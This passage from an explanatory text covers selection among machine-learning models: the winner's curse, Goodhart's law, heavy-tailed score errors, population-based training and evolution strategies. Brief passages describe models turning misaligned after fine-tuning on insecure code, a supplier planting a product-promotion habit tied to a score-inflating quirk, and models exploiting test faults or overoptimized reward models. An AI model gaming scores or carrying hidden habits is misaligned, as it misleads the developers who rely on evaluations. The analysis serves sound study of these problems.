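More recent work finds similar variation in the safety of the language models used in chatbots. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two base models and reports different harmfulness scores for models that differed only in their seeds. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow flawed task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Only two of 12 open-source models did this consistently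 across seeds. The models mastered the task before they became misaligned, so an early and a late checkpoint could score equally well on it even though only the late one was misaligned.

Developers can also select on this variation. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that requiring better behaviour under stress tests need not reduce ordinary accuracy. If so, a developer with several equally accurate models can choose among them, with little loss of accuracy, by adding a stress test that measures a trait the score had left out.

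### The winner's curse

With noisy scores, part of a winner's lead is luck, and if the candidates are equally good, all of it is. Suppose 40 models each have a true accuracy of exactly 80% and a developer tests them on 1,000 items. The standard error of each result, in percentage points, is

$$100 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} = 1.26$$

The highest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to have an accuracy of about 82.7%. This overestimate of 2.7 points is called the winner's curse, and on a fresh test the winner will average 80%.

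The figure is correct only if the models' errors are independent. Models that take the same test tend to fail the same hard items, and an unusually easy test raises all their scores. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the winner's apparent lead over the group falls from 2.7 to 1.9 points.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with agents that are part of the world they act in, suggests Bayesian reasoning as the remedy for this kind of error. In the normal case, that means shrinking every score toward the group's average by the factor

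$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

with $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ again the standard deviations of real quality and of the error. For 40 equal models the factor is zero and the correction removes the whole lead. If real accuracies also had a standard deviation of 1.26 points, it would remove half. However, when all the scores are equally noisy, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged. The developer gets a more honest forecast for the same winner.

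A larger test can't remove the luck that comes from the random seed used in training. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons of medical-imaging methods in which a new seed typically changes a model's accuracy by one point. Seeds alone then give the difference between two such models a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Even with an unlimited test, one model would have to lead by about 2.3 points before the chance that its method was really no better fell below 5%. They concluded that with realistic tests a lead should exceed 3 points. Their estimate of seed variation came from datasets with at most a few hundred test cases, and they expect less variation on larger ones. Seed luck is more of a problem when choosing a training method than when choosing a finished model. A developer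 who releases the winning network keeps any real advantage its seed gave it, but retraining with the same method from a new seed can lose that advantage.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

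Regressional Goodhart is the general form of the winner's curse. If the measure equals the goal plus noise, selecting for the measure also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, which is only partly related to skill. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. Selection also makes the measure less informative among the survivors. If a score correlates 0.5 with true value across a population and only the top 20% by score are kept, the correlation within that 20% is only about 0.26.

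In extremal Goodhart, selection moves the population into a range where the usual relationship between the score and the developer's goal no longer holds. Among chatbots that write 50 to 300 words, longer replies might be more helpful, but a program that keeps selecting for length could produce chatbots that write 3,000. This can happen because the developer fitted too simple a rule to the ordinary range, or because the relationship itself changes, as when a wind gauge starts reading too low above the speeds it was built for. Repeated selection with new variation makes this more likely than a single choice among existing models, because each round can produce candidates more extreme than any seen before.

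Causal Goodhart comes from intervention instead of selection. Someone acts on the measure or its causes, and the action changes how the measure relates to the goal. Two school tests might agree because good students do well on both, but they will agree less after a teacher trains the whole class in exam technique. At the extreme, the teacher changes the marks, which raises the measure without improving learning. A developer who trains a model on quiz questions and then selects models by a quiz runs the same risk.

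Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with different goals. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts how officials in French-colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. The second party can also exploit selection without any incentive scheme. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an agent who chooses a quantity that is unrelated to the agent's own goal across all candidates but becomes related to it among those that pass selection. For instance, a data supplier who wanted chatbots to promote its products could tie that habit to a quirk that inflates test scores. The habit might then be common among the selected models even if it was rare among the candidates.

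### Errors with heavy tails

Under regressional Goodhart with normal errors, stronger selection always raises expected true value, only by less than the score suggests. That can fail if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential decay. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied a score that is the sum of true value $V$ and error $X$. They proved that if only candidates above a threshold $t$ survive, then under certain conditions

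$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathrm{E}[V \mid V + X \geq t] = \mathrm{E}[V]$$

When the error in the score has a sufficiently heavy tail, the survivors at the strictest thresholds are no better than average. An enormous score is then far more likely to come from an enormous error alone than from high value combined with a smaller error.

The theorem requires that error and true value be independent and that true value have a much thinner tail than the error. The error's tail must also satisfy a condition slightly stricter than heaviness, which power laws and lognormal distributions both meet. Kwa and colleagues proved that the opposite happens when the error's tail thins out faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does. If such an error is independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value among the survivors grows without limit as the threshold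 rises.

The table shows, for one example, how far the survivors' average true value is above the population's, in standard deviations. True value is normally distributed, and the error has the same standard deviation. The error is normal in one column and heavy-tailed in the other (Student's $t$ with three degrees of freedom, rescaled).

| Share of candidates kept | Gain with normal error | Gain with heavy-tailed error |
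|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 64 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 200 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 470 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 1 in 4,500 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

The score's heavy tail hardly matters when selection is mild, as when a developer chooses among a dozen finished models. The gain from selecting on that score almost disappears when selection is extreme, so the theorem is mainly relevant to very large searches.

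Whether real errors have heavy tails depends on the score. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are networks that predict how highly people would rate a text. Rewards for thousands of sampled texts looked light-tailed in most of their checks and ambiguous in one. They also searched for texts with extreme rewards and found only modest ones, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. This evidence bears only indirectly on selection among networks, because the experiment measured rewards across texts rather than errors across a population of models. Heavy tails are more plausible when the score is open-ended, and Kwa and colleagues give trading profits as an example. They note that capping the reward would introduce its own error, because a trading program would then have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

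A percentage score can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, because it stops at 100, but it can fail in the same way. Suppose a test measures quality perfectly, except that one model in 1,000 has found a fault that gives it full marks whatever its quality. The top scorer among 100 candidates is on average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in quality. With 1,000 candidates, the average falls to 1.2, because there is a 63% chance that at least one has found the fault. With 10,000, at least one almost certainly has, and the top scorer is on average no better than a model picked at random.

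The independence condition is the hardest to defend, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds in practice. They give an example with light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of quality. The test is noisy for models within one standard deviation of average quality, with an error twice as spread out as quality itself, and exact for all others. A score of 8 could then come from a model of quality 8, which is almost impossible, or from one of quality 1 with an error of 7, which is merely very rare. Stricter selection therefore fills the top places with lucky, middling models. (Kwa and colleagues put their average quality in the limit at zero. The calculation actually gives one standard deviation above the mean, but in both cases improvement stops.)

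Strong selection can also do harm when the error in a score is not independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which continued optimization against small reward models lowered the true quality of the output. Because the rewards in their own measurements seemed light-tailed, they suspect that the features the reward models overrated also made the output worse. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when excessive optimization is useless for the true goal and strong when it does damage. They proved that which version applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalizes the problem without assuming independence.

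## Population-based training: copying the weights of better performers

Population-based training (PBT) is a way to find good hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, without a complete new run for every guess. Random search, the simplest alternative, starts many networks with randomly chosen settings and trains them all to the end, however badly they perform. PBT starts the same way but replaces weak networks during training. The final network has usually trained under a sequence of settings, which may suit it better than any fixed choice.

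### The algorithm line by line

Jaderberg and colleagues store the weights $\theta$, hyperparameters $h$, latest score $p$ and number of steps taken $t$ for each member of the population. The program runs the same loop for every member.

1. Step: make one gradient update under the current hyperparameters, $\theta \leftarrow \text{step}(\theta \mid h)$.
2. Eval: score the network, $p \leftarrow \text{eval}(\theta)$.
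3. Ready: check whether the member has trained for long enough since its last comparison. If it hasn't, skip to the last line.
4. Exploit: compare the member with the others, and either leave it alone or replace its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better member.
5. Explore: if the member received new weights, alter the copied hyperparameters and score the network again.
6. Update: write the member's new state to shared storage, where the other members' programs can find it.

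When training ends, the program returns the member with the highest score. The members coordinate only by reading and writing shared files, so slow ones don't hold up fast ones.

Jaderberg and colleagues used two versions of the exploit step. In the first, the program picks another member at random and compares the two members' last ten game scores with a t-test, which checks whether a difference in averages is larger than chance would explain. It copies the other member only if that member's average is higher and the difference passes the test. At the usual 5% level, if both members' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, their averages would have to differ by about 19 points. In the second version, a member in the bottom 20% of the population copies a random member of the top 20%.

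The explore step multiplies each hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, or draws a new value from the original range. For image generators, Jaderberg and colleagues used factors of 0.5 and 2.0 instead. Populations had 10 to 80 members. Game-playing agents trained for one to ten million game steps between comparisons. Translation systems trained for 2,000 of their 400,000 updates between comparisons, which allows about 200 comparisons per member.

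The factors 0.8 and 1.2 bias a setting slightly downward, even if it has no effect on the score. One increase and one decrease leave the setting at 96% of its original value, and 20 of each along a lineage leave it at 44%. In the Price equation, this bias belongs to the term for changes introduced in copying. Factors of 0.8 and 1.25 would cancel exactly.

### Two workers with incomplete objectives

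Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate PBT with a problem small enough to work by hand. The true objective depends on two numbers and has its maximum, 1.2, when both are zero:

$$Q(\theta) = 1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$$

The program can measure $Q$ but can't compute its gradient. Gradient steps have to use a surrogate, whose hyperparameters $h_0$ and $h_1$ determine how much each number counts:

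$$\hat Q(\theta \mid h) = 1.2 - (h_0\theta_0^2 + h_1\theta_1^2)$$

Two workers (members of the population) both start at (0.9, 0.9), where $Q = -0.42$. The first has $h = (1, 0)$, so its steps shrink only $\theta_0$. The second has $h = (0, 1)$, so its steps shrink only $\theta_1$. Without copying, each worker brings one value to zero and finishes at $Q = 1.2 - 0.81 = 0.39$.

Suppose that the weaker worker copies the stronger one's position every four steps but keeps its own surrogate, and that each step shrinks the relevant number by 10%. After four steps the workers are at (0.59, 0.90) and (0.90, 0.59). These positions score the same, so either worker could copy the other. Suppose the second copies the first. Four steps later the second worker is at (0.59, 0.59) and the first is at (0.39, 0.90). The first then copies the second, so each worker keeps building on the other's progress.

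| Steps | Best $Q$ without copying | Best $Q$ with copying |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Limit | 0.39 | 1.20 |

In the original example, the worker that receives a copy also changes its surrogate slightly. Jaderberg and colleagues found that the change helped only a little and that copying produced most of the improvement.

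Neither surrogate equals the true objective, yet the population reaches the true optimum because the outer loop decides which partial results to keep. This works here because every gradient step on either surrogate also raises $Q$ or leaves it unchanged. Jaderberg and colleagues accordingly advise that the score and the training objective should be correlated. (A later section covers myopic learners, for which the two can conflict.)

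### The results of 2017

Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with equally large populations that trained without copying. For translation and image generation, the comparison runs used learning-rate schedules that people had already tuned heavily.

| Task | Population | Measure | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 three-dimensional game levels | 40 | % of human performance | 93 | 106 |
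| Four Atari games | 80 | % of human performance | 147 | 181 |
| StarCraft II, six small games | 30 | % of human performance | 36 | 39 |
| English–German translation | 32 | BLEU on the test set | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation | 45 | ImageNet Inception score | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The gains were uneven, which the averages don't show. PBT raised the best agent's score on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man from 6,506 to 9,001, but made no difference on one of the StarCraft games. The game scores are for the best agent in each population, so some of that agent's lead over the others may be luck, both with PBT and without it.

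In the translation experiment, PBT improved BLEU by 0.52 on the texts used for selection but by 0.35 on a separate test set, so about a third of the apparent gain did not carry over.

The image experiment separated selection from reporting in a different way, by using two versions of the Inception score. This score rates a generator by feeding its images to a trained classifier. The score is high when the classifier confidently assigns each image to one class and the images together cover many classes. Published results used a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Jaderberg and colleagues instead selected on a version with a smaller classifier trained on CIFAR, a set of tiny pictures, because it was much faster and because they wanted to avoid fitting the generators to the score they would report. PBT raised the CIFAR version from 6.38 to 6.80, and the ImageNet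 version rose by a similar amount.

This is good evidence that PBT had not merely exploited quirks of the CIFAR classifier, though a weakness common to both scores would have gone undetected. The highest ImageNet score any PBT generator reached at any point was 7.02, so selecting on that score could have raised the reported result by 0.13. Jaderberg and colleagues also tried an exploit step in which each member copies another member, chosen at random, if that member scores higher. The best generator from this method nearly matched the best from the 20% rule on the CIFAR score, which guided selection (6.77 against 6.80), but fell further behind on the ImageNet score (6.74 against 6.89).

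### Which parts of the method matter

PBT gave small populations little advantage over random search. With ten agents, it did worse on two of the four Atari games, including Amidar (1,511 points against 1,742). With 20 agents it did better on all four, and with 80 it scored 3,018 on Amidar against 2,055 for random search. Jaderberg and colleagues recommend at least 20 members, because a small population can lose variety and settle on a poor solution.

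They also tested copying weights separately from copying and changing hyperparameters, using 20 agents on four DeepMind Lab levels. Relative to random search, copying only the weights performed 5% better on average across the levels, copying and changing only the hyperparameters performed 23% worse, and full PBT performed 22% better. Results for the two partial versions varied widely between levels, so these averages are rough, but they suggest that hyperparameters that work well for one network may work poorly for another with different weights.

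PBT's advantage also doesn't come only from finding one good combination of hyperparameters. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents with PBT's final hyperparameters fixed from the start, the agents did worse than under full PBT. For a translation model, PBT arrived at a schedule few people would try. The rate of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, rose almost tenfold, returned to its starting value and then slowly rose again.

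In both the Atari and the image experiments, every final network descended from a single initial network. If the ranking had never changed, the best of 45 networks would have taken over in about eight rounds of copying. The real populations kept several large families for much longer before one replaced the others. The final 45 networks are therefore related and may share habits that the score doesn't measure, although each has trained further since its last copy. A developer who uses an additional stress test to choose among them has fewer than 45 independent candidates.

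### The bias towards quick gains

PBT compares networks long before training ends, so it favours settings that improve performance quickly. Even a score that measures current performance perfectly is therefore an incomplete basis for choosing which networks to copy.

The learning rate is the clearest case. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical model of PBT, treats gradient descent as movement downhill plus random noise, whose strength typically depends on the learning rate. Cutting the rate reduces the noise, which usually improves the score at once, but it also slows later progress.

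Suppose two networks both have 60% accuracy. The first keeps its learning rate and gains one percentage point per interval. The second cuts its rate, jumps to 65% within one interval and then gains 0.2 points per interval. The first would catch up after six intervals, and it could still cut its own rate later and get the same jump. But if the program compares them after one interval, it may overwrite the first network with a copy of the second. The next round then starts from the lower rate, and any copy that lowers it again gets the same advantage.

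Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured the loss in accuracy on ImageNet. PBT chose the learning rate for 50 image classifiers, comparing them every 2,400 updates, or roughly every two passes through the data. A well-known hand-tuned schedule first cuts the rate at the 30th pass, which would be about 15 comparisons into a PBT run. PBT cut the rate from the start. New networks trained on PBT's schedules averaged 71.7% accuracy on the test set, against 76.6% for the hand-tuned schedule.

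Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, found the same problem in simulated robots that learn to walk and run. They trained 32 agents at a time for a billion steps, comparing them every million steps. The table gives the best agent's reward, averaged over the middle half of seven runs. The last column shows their own method, which compares agents at several frequencies.

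| Task | PBT, 50 million steps | PBT, 1 billion | Random search, 1 billion | Several frequencies, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 8,348 | 16,171 | 17,713 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,542 | 2,519 | 2,498 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,820 | 7,900 | 9,050 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,914 | 5,143 | 5,503 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,822 | 3,870 | 7,005 | 9,545 |

At 50 million steps, PBT was ahead of random search on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D. By a billion steps, it was behind on every task except Hopper. On Walker2D, PBT barely improved over the last 950 million steps. In one Humanoid run, the learning rate collapsed and the reward stopped rising after 340 million steps. Doulazmi and colleagues blame strong local optima, such as running on one leg, which an agent can leave only by first getting much worse.

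The downward drift from factors of 0.8 and 1.2 can't explain these results, because both studies used factors that cancel each other out. The choice of hyperparameters isn't the only cause either. Doulazmi and colleagues repeated the experiment with all hyperparameters fixed, so that PBT could only copy weights. On some tasks it still fell behind agents that trained independently, because frequent copying had removed variety that might have led to a better solution. On HalfCheetah, however, copying weights alone beat independent training by spreading the results of lucky runs.

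### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to compare agents less often. Doulazmi and colleagues tried comparing them every 10, 25 and 50 million steps, and most of these versions beat random search. The best interval depended on the task: 50 million steps was best on Humanoid, but 25 million was better than 50 million on HalfCheetah. Waiting longer also keeps poor agents in training for longer and adapts the settings less often.

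Their own method therefore divides the 32 agents into four groups of eight, which make comparisons every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. Within a group, copies of the top quarter replace the bottom quarter, as in PBT. The program also compares the third quarter with agents from other groups. If an agent from a slower group is better, the program copies both its weights and its hyperparameters, since the faster group has probably selected too heavily for short-term reward. If an agent from a faster group is better, the program copies only the weights, so the slower group gets the progress without a learning rate that may be too low. This method had the highest reward on all five tasks at both 50 million and one billion steps. However, a setting whose benefit takes much more than 50 million steps to appear can lose even in the slowest group.

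Dalibard and Jaderberg tried to predict long-term results instead of waiting for them. Their method, FIRE PBT, also divides the population into groups, and the program selects within the first group by current score, as usual. For the other groups, it regularly copies a member's weights and trains the copy under the settings of the next group down. In the ImageNet experiment, this in effect tests how well a network that has kept a high learning rate would do if the rate fell now. The program scores the original member by how quickly the copy improves compared with other copies at a similar level of performance. If the copy is improving clearly faster than the best member of the lower group, the copy's weights replace that member's.

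FIRE PBT's schedules reached 76.5% on ImageNet, almost the same as the hand-tuned schedule. Each experiment with 50 networks needed about 200 processor-core-days, compared with four for a single run, so the method is useful mainly when nobody knows a good schedule yet. It also assumes that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will finish better. Doulazmi and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, and left FIRE PBT out of their comparison because its code was not public and its paper lacked some necessary details.

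Another group of methods improves the explore step. Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts (2020), in *Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits*, replaced PBT's random changes with a statistical model. Their method, PB2, records how much each combination of settings improved the score in the interval that followed, and gives older records less weight. From these records it estimates the expected improvement $\mu(x)$ for any new settings $x$, along with the uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ of the estimate. It then chooses

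$$x = \arg\max_x \left[\mu(x) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x)\right]$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes the program try more settings that it knows little about.

PB2 is useful when there are few networks. With only four networks, PBT did worse than random search on three of four control tasks. PB2 beat PBT on the same three, by 24%, 48% and 57%, and was 8% worse on the fourth. With eight networks, its advantage on two of the tasks shrank to 5% and 11%. In *Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL*, Parker-Holder, Desai and colleagues (2021) extended PB2 to settings that are a choice between categories, such as whether to flip or crop the images a network trains on. On seven video games, with PB2's average score set to 100, the best extended version averaged 112 and PBT averaged 86.

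PB2 has a mathematical guarantee that, under certain conditions, its choices approach the best available ones over time. But the guarantee assumes that earlier settings don't affect how much improvement is available in each interval, and in real training they do. For example, cutting the learning rate early can be the best choice for the current interval but reduce what later intervals can achieve. In Doulazmi and colleagues' experiments, PB2 also fell behind random search in the long run, so a more efficient search for settings evidently doesn't remove the bias. However, they used 32 agents, and PB2's main advantage is with small populations.

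The 2021 extension has a further weakness. It selected agents on the game levels used for training, so it may have removed the agents that would have done best on new levels. The paper acknowledges this and suggests selecting on a separate set of levels.

### Where developers use it now

PBT is still used mostly for reinforcement learning in simulations. Doulazmi and colleagues call it popular among practitioners in this area, citing examples such as work by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) on driving policies that learn through self-play. Its best-known uses are in multiplayer games, which a later section covers. *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026) applies PBT to artificial life, with 30 simulated worlds in which small neural networks compete for territory. Every five rounds, the program replaces a quarter of the worlds.

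*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) used a form of PBT as a baseline for training agents on one task after another. Eight agents shared the training budget of a single agent. PBT preserved earlier skills better than the other reinforcement learning methods, but selection was not the main reason. On two tasks, a single agent that made an eighth of the usual number of updates learned and remembered about as much as the population. On HalfCheetah, which needs many updates, the single agent learned less than the population.

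PBT has rarely been used to train language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, adapted it to reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers. Some settings make each update far slower than others, so their program compares models after equal running time. The scores are also noisy. The selection set for logic puzzles had just 229 items, so with one attempt per puzzle an accuracy of 77% would have a standard error of 2.8 points. The program therefore replaces a model only if it is in the bottom quarter and trails the best by a wide margin. If a model in the bottom quarter trails by less, it keeps its weights and only its settings change.

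Xu and colleagues trained eight copies of a four-billion-weight model on these puzzles, starting either from carefully tuned settings or from plausible but poor ones. The table gives accuracy on separate test puzzles near the end of training. The "best" model is the one with the highest score on the selection set.

| Method | Tuned start, average (%) | Tuned start, best (%) | Poor start, average (%) | Poor start, best (%) |
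|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight independent runs | 75.4 | 78.0 | 40.9 | 45.9 |
| Copying only | 77.7 | 77.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 |
| Copying and changing settings | 77.6 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 76.7 |

For a developer who will release one model and already has good settings, the gain on this task was only 0.1 points. From a poor start, the gain was about 31 points, mostly because copying rescued runs that would otherwise have deteriorated. The method also raised average performance on three other sets of tasks, where Xu and colleagues report a larger advantage when starting from tuned settings than on the puzzles. The comparison slightly favours PBT, because it could also change the temperature (the amount of randomness in a model's answers) during evaluation, while the independent runs kept it fixed. In preliminary experiments, Xu and colleagues let a language model make the copying and tuning decisions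 instead of fixed rules, but the results were fragile and depended heavily on the prompt.

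## Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms: searching the weights directly

Population-based training still trains networks by gradient descent and uses selection to guide it. Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies (ES) do not use gradient descent. Both make copies of a network, add random noise to each copy's weights, and score the results. A genetic algorithm keeps the copies that score best, while an evolution strategy uses the scores to combine the noise from all the copies into one update.

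### The genetic algorithm

The Atari experiments of Such and colleagues, described earlier, started from 1,000 networks with random weights. In each round, truncation selection kept the top 20 as parents. Apart from the unaltered champion, every member of the next population was a noisy copy of a randomly chosen parent:

$$\theta' = \theta + \sigma\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

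Here $\varepsilon$ contains one random number per weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise (0.002 in these experiments). The program never mixes the weights of two parents, so every network's weights are those of an initial network plus the noise added along its lineage.

Most of that noise has nothing to do with the score. If the score changes in proportion to small changes in the weights, a copy's score depends only on how far its noise moves it along the gradient. Keeping the top 2% gives a selection intensity of 2.42, so the survivors' noise averages $2.42\sigma$ in that direction. But in a network with four million weights, the noise has a total length of $\sigma\sqrt{4{,}000{,}000} = 2{,}000\sigma$. For each unit a survivor moves in the direction that raises the score, it moves over 800 units in directions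 that don't affect the score. The useful movement adds up over successive rounds while the rest partly cancels, so after 100 rounds the ratio would be about 80 to one.

### An evolution strategy step by step

An evolution strategy keeps only one set of weights, the parent. In the version that Qiu and colleagues used for language models, each round goes as follows.

1. Draw $N$ noise vectors $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_N$.
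2. Score each noisy copy, $R_i = f(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon_i)$.
3. Convert the scores into z-scores, $Z_i$, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
4. Move the parent by the weighted average of the noise, and discard the copies.

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

This update follows a gradient, although nobody computes one. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, set out the standard derivation. It concerns the average score of the parent's noisy copies, which is not the same as the parent's own score:

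$$J(\theta) = \mathrm{E}\left[f(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\right] = \int f(x)\,p(x \mid \theta)\,dx$$

Here $p(x \mid \theta)$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma$ centred on the parent. Moving the parent shifts the bell curve and leaves $f$ unchanged, so only $p$ needs differentiating. The gradient of a normal density with respect to its centre is the density times $(x-\theta)/\sigma^2$, and $x - \theta = \sigma\varepsilon$. Therefore

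$$\nabla J(\theta) = \int f(x)\,\frac{x-\theta}{\sigma^2}\,p(x \mid \theta)\,dx = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{E}\left[\varepsilon\, f(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\right]$$

The right-hand side contains scores and noise but no derivative of $f$, so the score can be discontinuous, such as a count of correct answers. Because the noise averages zero, subtracting the mean score doesn't change the expected direction, and it makes the estimate vary much less.

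Suppose there are two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the score is $f = 10 - (a-2)^2 - (b-1)^2$. The parent is at (1, 2), where the score is 8, and $\sigma$ is 0.1.

| Noise | Copy's weights | Score | Score minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (1.10, 2.05) | 8.0875 | +0.1000 |
| (−0.5, 1) | (0.95, 2.10) | 7.6875 | −0.3000 |
| (−1, −1) | (0.90, 1.90) | 7.9800 | −0.0075 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | (1.05, 1.95) | 8.1950 | +0.2075 |

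To estimate the gradient, multiply each noise vector by the last column, add the results, and divide by $N\sigma = 0.4$:

$$\hat g_a = \frac{0.1000 + 0.1500 + 0.0075 + 0.1038}{0.4} = 0.90, \qquad \hat g_b = \frac{0.0500 - 0.3000 + 0.0075 - 0.1038}{0.4} = -0.87$$

The true gradient is (2, −2), so the estimate points in almost the right direction but is less than half as long. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parent moves to (1.09, 1.91) and scores 8.34, higher than any of the four copies. (Using z-scores would change only the length of the step.) A genetic algorithm that kept the top scorer would have moved to (1.05, 1.95) and scored 8.20.

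The copy in the top row scored above average even though its noise moved $b$ the wrong way. In the evolution strategy, the other copies outweighed it, but if a genetic algorithm had selected it, its descendants would have inherited the wrong change to $b$.

This averaging helps, but in a large network the random part of an update is still much longer than the useful part. If the score is again proportional to small changes in the weights, the ratio of their lengths is about $\sqrt{d/N}$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $N$ is the number of copies. With four million weights and 1,000 copies, the ratio is about 63, compared with over 800 for the genetic algorithm. With four billion weights and 30 copies, as in some experiments on language models, it is about 11,500.

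### Weights that tolerate noise

Because an evolution strategy raises the average score of noisy copies, it favours weights whose neighbours also score well. Suppose the score forms a bell-shaped peak of height $h$ and width $s$ around some good setting of the weights. With the parent exactly at the top, the average score of its copies is

$$J = h\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\right)^{-d/2}$$

Suppose a network has two weights, an evolution strategy adds noise of 0.3 to them, and the score has two peaks. Networks sampled around a peak of height 1.0 and width 0.2 score 0.31 on average, while those around a peak of height 0.9 and width 1 average 0.83. The lower peak is therefore much better for an evolution strategy, even though a network at its top scores less than one at the top of the higher peak.

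Qiu and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Joel Lehman and colleagues that tested for this effect. Lehman's group compared an evolution strategy with finite differences on simple artificial problems. Finite differences estimates the gradient of a single candidate's score by making very small changes to that candidate. The group found that the two methods could search in different places. They also added noise to the weights of networks that controlled a simulated walking humanoid. Networks from the evolution strategy kept more of their performance than networks from gradient-based reinforcement learning.

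A genetic algorithm exerts similar pressure through inheritance. A lineage lasts only if enough of its altered copies score well, which is the survival of the flattest described earlier. In the model that Harris reviews, the long-run growth rate of a lineage around a bell-shaped peak is

$$\lambda = f_{\max}\left(\frac{2}{2 + \nu + \sqrt{\nu^2 + 4\nu}}\right)^{d/2}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}$$

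The table compares the two formulas for ten weights.

| Peak width, in multiples of the noise | Growth rate of a lineage (% of maximum) | Average score of copies in an evolution strategy (% of peak) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 59 |
| 10 | 61 | 95 |
| 30 | 85 | 99 |

A narrow peak penalises the lineage more heavily because each copy starts from wherever its parent had drifted, so the displacements build up, whereas an evolution strategy draws all its copies around the same centre. Harris's formula assumes that networks leave copies in proportion to their fitness, as under roulette selection, so the percentages would differ under truncation selection.

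Qiu and colleagues expect noise-tolerant models to hold up better against adversarial attacks and later fine-tuning. That could be useful, but selection pressure protects only behaviour that the score rewards. It protects a bad habit that raises the score but not a careful refusal that contributes nothing to it.

The pressure also weakens as the noise gets smaller. Sarkar and colleagues proved that if $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$ as networks grow, the update converges to the ordinary gradient for a broad class of scores, including some discontinuous ones. An evolution strategy then doesn't favour broad peaks. With noise well above that scale, the update can diverge. The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't establish which case applies to a particular fine-tuning run.

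### How the results compare with gradient descent

Stephen Whitelam and colleagues showed in 2021 that a very simple form of evolution is equivalent to gradient descent with added noise, provided the mutations are small. The argument is easiest to follow for a program that mutates one network and keeps the mutation only if the loss $L$ doesn't rise. A small mutation changes the loss by about $\sigma\,\varepsilon \cdot \nabla L$. The program therefore rejects mutations that point uphill and accepts those that point downhill, and the average movement is

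$$-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{\nabla L}{\lVert \nabla L \rVert}$$

In all other directions, positive and negative changes are equally likely and cancel on average. Whitelam's group also found in simulations that the match held for mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks. Qiu and colleagues cite supporting work from 2017, in which an evolution strategy with a large enough population came close to the performance of stochastic gradient descent on a network of about three million weights.

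The equivalence holds for the average of many runs. Any single run also makes random movements that gradient descent would not, and these can change traits that don't affect the loss.

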